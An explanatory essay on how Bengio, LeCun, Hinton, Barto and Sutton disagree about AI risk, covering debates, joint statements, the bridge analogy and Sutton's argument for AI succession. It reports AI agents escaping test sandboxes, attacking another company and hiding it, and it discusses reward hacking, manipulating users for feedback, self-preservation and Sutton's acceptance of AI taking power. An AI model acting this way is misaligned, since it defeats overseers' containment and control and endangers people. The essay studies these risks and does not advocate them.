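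Another argument is that errors accumulate. If each word a model produces has a 1% chance of taking the answer off course, and the answer can never recover, a 500-word answer has a 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, chance of staying on course. The arithmetic is right, but the assumption that the answer can never recover is wrong, because reasoning models go back and correct their own steps. The argument about data has held up better, at least for robots.

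LeCun also denies that intelligence brings a wish to dominate. In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 article in Scientific American, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people and other animals have survival instincts because they evolved, and that AI did not evolve. This is a good answer to films about vengeful robots but a weaker one to Bengio, whose main worry is that an AI could seek to preserve itself as a step toward some other goal, which requires no instinct. Bengio also warns that a system trained to imitate people may pick up their instinct for self-preservation, and that some people may give AI that goal on purpose.

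LeCun's third claim is that releasing open models, whose weights anyone can download, is safer than letting a few companies control everyone's source of information. Many people can inspect and adapt an open model, and he expects defenders to have better AI than attackers. Bengio shares the worry about concentrated power, but he points out that a small amount of further training can turn a harmless model into a dangerous one at almost no cost. Once the weights are public, nobody can recall them. Better AI also may not be enough for defenders, because they have to repair every weakness and an attacker needs to find only one.

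### A machine with guardrails among its goals

LeCun set out his alternative in a 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. One part of the machine estimates the current state of its surroundings, another proposes a sequence of actions, and a world model predicts what would follow. LeCun would train the world model largely on video, to predict a summary of what comes next and ignore details such as the movement of every leaf. Another part scores how bad each predicted outcome is, and the machine searches for the plan with the lowest total score. Designers permanently fix some of the scoring rules, which serve as the guardrails.

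Suppose a kitchen robot has to carry a knife to the sink. The direct route takes 2 seconds and passes close to a child, and the detour takes 5. The robot chooses the route with the fewest penalty points, counting 1 for each second and 100 for moving a blade near a person. The direct route gets 102 points and the detour 5, so it takes the detour. No instruction from a user can remove the penalty, which is a real advantage over chatbots, whose limits come from training on examples. But if the robot fails to recognise the child, or if it is carrying boiling water and the designers only wrote a penalty for blades, the direct route gets 2 points and the robot takes it.

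Both men therefore want a world model. LeCun would connect it to goals and let it act, while Bengio would do neither. By Bengio's definition, LeCun's system would be an agent with all three dangerous properties.

LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, left the company at the end of 2025 and founded AMI Labs to build such systems. AMI Labs announced in March 2026 that it had raised about $1 billion. In June, LeCun warned that AI companies faced a "big bubble explosion" unless they raised their prices, according to Constantin (2026), in *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble*. He has a commercial interest in language models failing, just as LawZero depends on people taking the risk seriously.

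LeCun's tone has become harsher. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, he told Forlini (2026) that he has "zero concerns" about the recent incidents with rogue agents. He called Anthropic's Dario Amodei "completely deluded" and described effective altruism, a philosophical movement that has long worried about AI, as "super toxic". He also said that executives who warn that AI could kill everyone are frightening the public and damaging their own industry, but neither this criticism nor the insults bear on whether the warnings are true.

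### The Munk Debate

Bengio and LeCun debated whether AI research and development poses an existential threat at the Munk Debate in Toronto on 22 June 2023. Bengio and Max Tegmark argued that it does, against LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell. Bengio said he had expected human-level AI to be far off until ChatGPT and GPT-4 changed his mind. LeCun conceded that superhuman AI was possible and that a badly designed system could go wrong, but said people would not build it that way. He thought extinction by AI was about as likely as extinction by an asteroid. Mitchell dismissed the threat as speculation, so she and LeCun disagreed about what AI could become.

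Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the motion and 33% opposed it. The final vote was 61% to 39% according to the recording, but Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) reports a swing of only 3 points, which would make it 64% to 36%. LeCun and Mitchell won by either count because the winner is the side that gains votes, but most of the audience still saw an existential threat. The voting system broke down at the end and people voted by email, so a difference in who replied could explain such a small shift.

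### What the incidents of 2026 show

The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best test so far of whether AI systems adopt subgoals that nobody gave them. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," LeCun told Forlini. He is right that people gave the agents their assignment, but nobody had asked them to attack another company or hide what they did. The agents adopted those aims because doing so helped them complete the assignment, as Bengio's argument predicts. This required no wish to dominate, but the attack was not an attempt to gain lasting control either.

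LeCun blames the "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the closed environments that were supposed to contain the agents, and considers such incidents "totally preventable". Better containment probably would have stopped this one, and an OpenAI safety researcher has also complained that AI companies understand too little about security. But The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported other recent cases in which AI systems broke out of test environments and gained internet access without their developers' permission.

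LeCun's explanation also undermines what he said in Toronto, where he relied on developers being too sensible to build unsafe systems. If leading companies cannot design a secure sandbox, they may not write a complete list of guardrails either. LeCun's fixed costs work only for dangers that the designers thought of and the machine recognises. Bengio's design also has to interpret safety rules and can misread them, but it at least blocks an action if any plausible reading forbids it.

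On timing, LeCun said in Seoul on 12 October 2026 that an AI takeover was science fiction and that current AI was not smart enough to control humanity, according to the Korean news site iNews24. The International AI Safety Report had said much the same about current systems in February. LeCun added that, apart from mathematics and software development, AI only reproduces knowledge people already have. That exception is important because an AI system would need software skills to break into other computers or help build its successor.

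LeCun also argued that AI improves gradually across many fields, so no superhuman system can suddenly appear. Bengio and colleagues likewise doubt that there will be one decisive moment, and they expect the risk to rise steadily as abilities such as hacking and persuasion improve. But gradual progress helps only if people use the time it gives them. LeCun also thinks aircraft are harder to build safely than AI with proper standards. But engineers made flying safe partly by investigating crashes, and nobody could investigate a permanent loss of control afterwards.

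Even if LeCun is right about the limits of language models, that does little to reduce the danger Bengio describes. AMI Labs is trying to build a machine that understands the physical world and plans in it, as language models can't, and its success would bring that danger closer.

### Where the five laureates stand

The laureates' signatures show a similar division. The table covers four joint statements: the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, the call for a ban in the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, and *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which criticises Anthropic. The table names only laureates whose signatures are on record, so a missing name doesn't prove that someone refused to sign.

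| Date | Subject | What the signers want | Laureates |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | pause letter | a pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Bengio |
| May 2023 | extinction risk | to make reducing the risk a global priority | Hinton, Bengio, Barto |
| October 2025 | superintelligence | a ban until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public supports it | Hinton, Bengio |
| November 2026 | Anthropic | to reject its claim to be a safe AI company | none on the list of 18 November |

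LeCun did not sign the extinction statement, as DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* noted. Sutton probably didn't either, because Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* mentions "an author" of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning and names only Barto. BetaKit's *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call* confirms that Hinton and Bengio signed the superintelligence statement. People who fear AI and people who want it to advance faster both signed the statement on Anthropic. Adam Oberman, one of Bengio's co-authors on Scientist AI, also signed it.

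Other researchers fall between the two camps. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. The median was 10% when the question specified that people had failed to control the AI. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance.

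Hinton's usual estimate of 10–20% is therefore above the survey median but not unusual, while LeCun's asteroid comparison puts him far below it. Bengio treats the probability as unknown, Barto signed without endorsing a number, and Sutton rejects the warnings. The survey dates from autumn 2023, before AI agents had broken out of any sandbox, so it is a poor guide to what researchers think now.

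## What did Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton say about releasing AI without safeguards?

Barto said AI companies were releasing software to millions of people without safeguards, and that this was bad engineering. Many reports attribute the same complaint to Sutton, but he thinks fears about AI are exaggerated and argues against mandatory safety requirements. He expects AI to succeed humanity as the leading form of intelligence and thinks people should welcome this change.

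### Who said what in March 2025

Barto and Sutton both spoke to the Financial Times for its report on the award of 5 March 2025. "Releasing software to millions of people without safeguards is not good engineering practice," Barto said, as quoted in Slashdot's *Turing Award Winners Sound Alarm on Hasty AI Deployment* (2025). He compared it to testing a bridge by having people use it. Sutton used the word "hype" to describe the companies' talk of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at all kinds of mental work.

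Weatherbed, in *Latest Turing Award winners again warn of AI dangers*, and TechSpot credited the bridge comparison to both laureates, but all the direct quotations about companies' conduct in the two articles are Barto's. He told the Financial Times that engineers had developed ways to limit the harm technology does, and that he didn't see AI companies using them. He also disliked their motive, which he described as building huge data centres and charging people to use the software.

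In BetaKit's *New Turing Award winner Richard Sutton calls doomers “out of line”*, Sutton called concerns about AI "overblown", said he disliked the term AI safety, and said his greatest fear was that AI would become a scapegoat for the world's problems. He did think people should worry about believing what chatbots tell them, but he called that "a problem with people being gullible", whereas Barto blames the companies that make faulty AI products. The only firm limit Sutton set was that he would not work on AI for weapons.

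Reports of two joint interviews differ on Barto's view of AI risk. According to the AP story in the Daily Hampshire Gazette, he disagreed with Sutton's dismissal of the threat to humanity and said, "You have to be cognizant of potential unexpected consequences." Axios' *Pioneers of reinforcement learning named Turing award winners* reported that both men found current fears overblown. The AP version is more convincing, since Barto had signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk. Even the optimistic remark Axios quoted from him was conditional on people taking "sufficient caution".

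### How well the bridge comparison holds up

A bridge engineer calculates the loads before anyone starts building. Under the usual US design rules for highway bridges, the engineer multiplies the weight of the main structure by 1.25 and the traffic load by 1.75. A bridge that weighs 200 tonnes and should carry 100 tonnes of traffic must therefore withstand at least 200 · 1.25 + 100 · 1.75 = 425 tonnes, which is 125 tonnes more than the combined weight of the bridge and its traffic. Inspectors check the materials and the construction, and engineers park loaded lorries on some bridges before they open to the public. Inspections continue as long as the bridge is open.

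AI companies do more before a release than Barto's remark suggests. In 2026 the leading developers test whether a new model helps with biological weapons or hacking, check it for deception, and pay people to attack its safeguards. Some give early access to outside bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute.

Such tests can give a company reason to hold a model back. But the company usually sets the standard, runs most of the tests and makes the decision itself, whereas a contractor who builds a public bridge can't certify it alone.

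The comparison also makes AI testing look easier than it is. Engineers can calculate the stress in a beam from its shape and material, but nobody can calculate what a model will do from its weights, so developers have to test it on samples. If 1,000 test conversations produce no dangerous answer, the true failure rate could still be about 0.3%, because the upper limit at 95% confidence is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests. At 100 million conversations a day, that would mean 300,000 dangerous answers daily. This estimate assumes that the tests resemble real use, but some users will deliberately look for weaknesses that the testers missed.

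In another respect the comparison is unfair to the companies. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can release it to a few users, watch what happens and withdraw it within hours, which nobody can do with a bridge. But unlike a bridge, an AI system can escape while it is being tested. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 escaped from a test and had not been released, so safeguards that began on release day would have come too late.

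Principle 2.5 of ACM's 2018 Code of Ethics suits AI better than the bridge comparison does. It requires "extraordinary care" to identify and reduce the risks of machine learning systems. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, its developers must reassess them frequently while people use it, or not deploy it. ACM therefore rules out testing a system only once, though it does not require the certainty of a load calculation. Barto's complaint is close to this professional standard, which was set by the society that gave him the prize. ACM can hold its members to the code, but not the companies that employ them.

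### Rewards that produce unwanted behaviour

Barto and Sutton had given a more technical warning in the second edition of their textbook, published in 2018. In section 17.6, on the future of AI, they explain that a reward describes the behaviour a designer wants only indirectly. The designer finds out how well the reward matches the intention once the agent has learned. Agents often discover unexpected ways to collect reward, some of them harmful. Barto and Sutton compare this to Goethe's sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to fetch water and floods the house. They conclude that careful reward design is essential when an agent acts in the real world and people can't check its actions or easily interrupt it.

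For example, suppose a cleaning robot gets one point for each piece of dirt it picks up. If the room contains five pieces, cleaning it earns 5 points. But if the robot picks up a piece, tips it out again and repeats this for 100 steps, it earns 50. The learning method is working correctly when it finds this behaviour, because it earns the most reward. If the designer then deducts points for tipping out dirt, the robot may learn to knock over flowerpots to make more dirt to pick up.

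Sutton discussed rewards again in a 2025 paper with David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo. They predicted an "era of experience" in which agents learn mainly from the results of their own actions. They suggested basing rewards on real-world measurements and adjusting them with user feedback. Silver said in a podcast that a system rewarded for human well-being would change course once it detected that people were distressed.

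Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objects in *The era of experience has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) that such an agent could also raise its score by forcing or manipulating people into giving better feedback. Adjusting the mixture of measurements doesn't help if every available mixture rewards something dangerous. He adds that today's chatbots get much of their decent behaviour from imitating human text, and that an agent trained almost entirely by reward would not. Byrnes admits that the proposal is vague and that he may have misread parts of it. He also assumes that the agent is capable enough to overpower or deceive its users. If it is, though, his objection is the textbook's warning applied to Sutton's later plan, and Silver's answer doesn't address it.

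### Sutton's argument for succession

At a conference in Toronto in 2023, Sutton questioned whether AI should always share human goals. Rifat reports in *What is the future of AI alignment?* that Sutton called it arrogant to assume human goals were the best ones, and wrong to treat powerful AI systems as slaves. He said people should consider treating some of them as citizens, though he made an exception for systems such as self-driving cars. The newsletter Turing Post quotes him as expecting "technologically enhanced humans and then AIs" to be humanity's successors.

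He gave the argument in four steps in September 2025, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel:

1. Humanity has no government or organisation that can impose a single view of how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level, and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will inevitably gain resources and power.

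Sutton concludes that succession to AI, or to humans enhanced by AI, is inevitable. He called all four steps of his argument "clear and sure to happen", and his conclusion depends on that certainty. If each step had a 90% chance given the ones before, the chance of all four would be 0.9⁴, about 66%.

The first step of Sutton's argument doesn't establish enough to support his conclusion. To ban superintelligence, governments would only have to agree on the ban, not on how to run the world. In 1987, countries that agreed on little else agreed to cut the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. AI is harder to ban because it promises far greater profits and military advantages, but agreement is still possible.

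The last step conflates intelligence with power. *All Watched Over* (2026), an essay on the blog Windows on Theory, accepts that AI will become far more intelligent than people but denies that people must accept AI rulers, because institutions and legislators can decide how much control to give away. This is right about the near future, but it is less reassuring about a superintelligence that could manipulate the people making those decisions, as Hinton fears. Hinton and Sutton both expect greater intelligence to bring power, but Sutton encourages people to think positively about it.

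Part of Sutton's optimism comes from a long view of history. He told Patel that the universe has passed through ages of dust, stars and life, and is now entering an age of designed beings. In his view, people produce intelligent children without understanding how intelligence works, but the designers of an AI would understand it and could improve it. Developers of today's neural networks, however, often can't explain what training has produced. Sutton's description may fit the AI he hopes to build, but only if the understanding comes first, which his four steps don't guarantee.

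### Why he prefers cooperation to central control

Sutton believes that the politics of AI resembles the politics of people. In the abstract of a talk, *The future of AI*, he wrote that in both we should avoid central control based on fear and seek decentralised cooperation, in which many parties with different goals make their own decisions and deal with each other voluntarily. According to The Logic's *Sutton warns of risk of ‘centralized control of AI’*, he regards calls for pauses, safety requirements and limits on computing power as attempts at central control, and likens them to tariffs and restrictions on speech. The same objection would apply to a rule requiring companies to test their models before release, so crediting him with Barto's bridge comparison is especially misleading.

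Sutton's reasons are partly about human government. According to NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge*, he worries that central authorities could abuse their power and become authoritarian, or slow everything down with "sclerotic friction". He also thinks that rules motivated by fear could create conflict between parties that would otherwise get along. The danger of abuse is real, and Bengio also worries about concentrated power, but few people think that having a central authority inspect bridges is a step towards tyranny.

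Cooperation among people also depends on a rough balance of power. Suppose two parties would each gain 3 from trade, but either could instead seize goods worth 5. If they are equally strong, the attacker would lose 4 in the fight and gain only 1 overall, so trade is better. If one side is so strong that it would lose only 1, it would gain 4 by seizing the goods, and it will trade only if it cares about the other side or somebody enforces the rules. Byrnes gives the example of Europeans in the Americas, who could have profited from trade but often profited more from killing or enslaving people and taking what they had.

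Such an imbalance follows from Sutton's own argument, because he expects the most intelligent beings to gain power over time. His preference for decentralised cooperation therefore makes most sense before succession, when people least need it as protection against AI. Barto is more cautious about what happens when many learning systems interact. In *A Rewarding Line of Work*, in Communications of the ACM, he said that such systems might reward each other for working towards a common goal, but those with different goals could come into conflict.

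### A likely outcome and a good one

Succession could be inevitable and still be bad. Death is inevitable, but people still try to postpone it and avoid its worst forms. Patel accepted all four of Sutton's steps but pressed him on this point. He said that the Industrial Revolution and the Bolshevik Revolution were both change, and that a Russian who disliked the tsar would still have wanted to know which kind was coming.

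Sutton said succession could have good or bad outcomes, and that people should try to make the future good. But he considers the present world "pretty bad", which makes him open to change, and he pointed out that most people have no say over nuclear weapons or governments anyway. He warned against feeling entitled, as if humans should always get their way because they were here first. He thinks that because people disagree about how the distant future should go, trying to dictate it leads to conflict, and that they do better to pursue more local goals.

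This is a fair reply to anyone with a detailed plan for the next thousand years, but not to the smaller demand that AI should not kill or subjugate people, on which there is far more agreement. Having little influence is also no reason to give it up. Patel suggested treating AI as good parents treat children, teaching it to be honest and to refuse to do harm but not planning its whole life. Sutton first asked whether any values were universal, then accepted that teaching general principles was reasonable. He added that change should be voluntary and not imposed on people.

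That last condition is hard to reconcile with the rest of his position. A change is voluntary only if people can refuse it, but Sutton says that succession will come anyway and that nobody should resist it. He has also compared an off switch for an AI to one for a disobedient child. The comparison depends on the AI already having a child's moral standing, and it omits the risk of an AI taking over the world, which parents don't usually have to fear from a child.

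A Wall Street Journal writer asked Sutton whether he would be at peace with AI wiping out humanity. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes him as saying "I think it would be OK" if people were really holding the universe back from being the best it could be. That condition matters, and Byrnes, one of Sutton's harshest critics, doesn't think he wants people to die. Byrnes thinks Sutton sees only two options, suppressing AI or accepting whatever it does, and prefers the second despite its downsides. That leaves out a third option, which is to work, before AI becomes powerful, on making it treat people well.

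Sutton has also argued that it is too early to worry about AIs that don't exist yet. As Byrnes replies, Sutton reasons about the algorithms of future systems to predict how they will learn, so others may reason about their motives in the same way. Sutton himself reasoned about a future AI's goals in the interview with Patel. He said that an AI that sent out copies of itself to learn and then merged their knowledge back in might absorb viruses or "hidden goals", which could destroy it. He presented this as a danger to the AI, but an AI with hidden goals would be a danger to people as well.

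### Oak Lab, forecasts and the prize money

In July 2026 Sutton left Keen Technologies, the AI company of the game programmer John Carmack, and founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. In the announcement, quoted by Constantin (2026) in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, he wrote that current deep learning methods are "weak and inefficient" and need fundamentally new ideas. Sutton and Javed start from what they call the big world hypothesis, the idea that the world is too large for any system to learn everything in advance, so an agent has to keep learning while it works. Nichols (2026), in *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*, reports that their algorithms neither store nor replay data. Their long-term aim is an agent with a trillion parameters that runs on 20 watts, as much as a few light bulbs.

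Networks that keep learning tend to overwrite what they learned before, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Sutton calls it "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. He relies on the ideas behind continual backpropagation, which regularly resets a few of a network's least useful units so that it can keep learning. Sutton also told reporters in Shanghai that he wants agents to reward themselves for making progress in learning, according to the Chinese business outlet 第一财经. A baby, for example, moves on to another toy when it can learn nothing more from the first. A reward for learning progress doesn't include what people want, so designers would have to add that separately.

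If Oak Lab succeeds, the testing before release that Barto demands will no longer be enough. An agent that learns from every user may behave differently a month after it was tested, so its developers would have to keep checking it, as ACM's code requires. Governments would also find control harder, because limits on computing power can work while the strongest systems need huge data centres, but not if one runs on 20 watts.

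Sutton told the same reporters that spreading knowledge openly lowers the risk of misuse. But Oak Lab is a for-profit company, and he said it would need to patent some of its ideas in the short term. At a Shanghai conference in September 2025, he had said that organisations and people who benefit from fear of AI were stoking it (Shanghai Municipal Government, *AI fear exaggerated*, 2025). Sutton himself now has a commercial interest in people not fearing AI, but we can't tell who is right from either side's interests.

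His forecasts suggest he doesn't think powerful AI is far away. *“经验时代”的ChatGPT时刻何时到来？* (金, 2026) reports that in July 2026 he gave a 10% chance that people would understand intelligence at a deep level by 2030, and 50% by 2040. Spread evenly, that is about a 6% chance in each year of the 2030s if it hasn't happened already. In March 2025 he had told BetaKit there was a 25% chance that someone would create human-like intelligence by 2030, and 50% by 2040. The lower figure for 2030 in the later forecast doesn't necessarily mean he has become more doubtful, because a company could build such a system without understanding it. Either way, a 50% chance by 2040 leaves little time to find rewards that are safe to give it.

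Neither laureate had firmly decided what to do with the prize money when Communications of the ACM asked. Sutton said he would probably give his share to the Openmind Research Institute, a nonprofit he co-founded in 2023 to let young scientists work on basic questions without other duties. Barto, who retired in 2012, hoped to pay for graduate fellowships at the University of Massachusetts.
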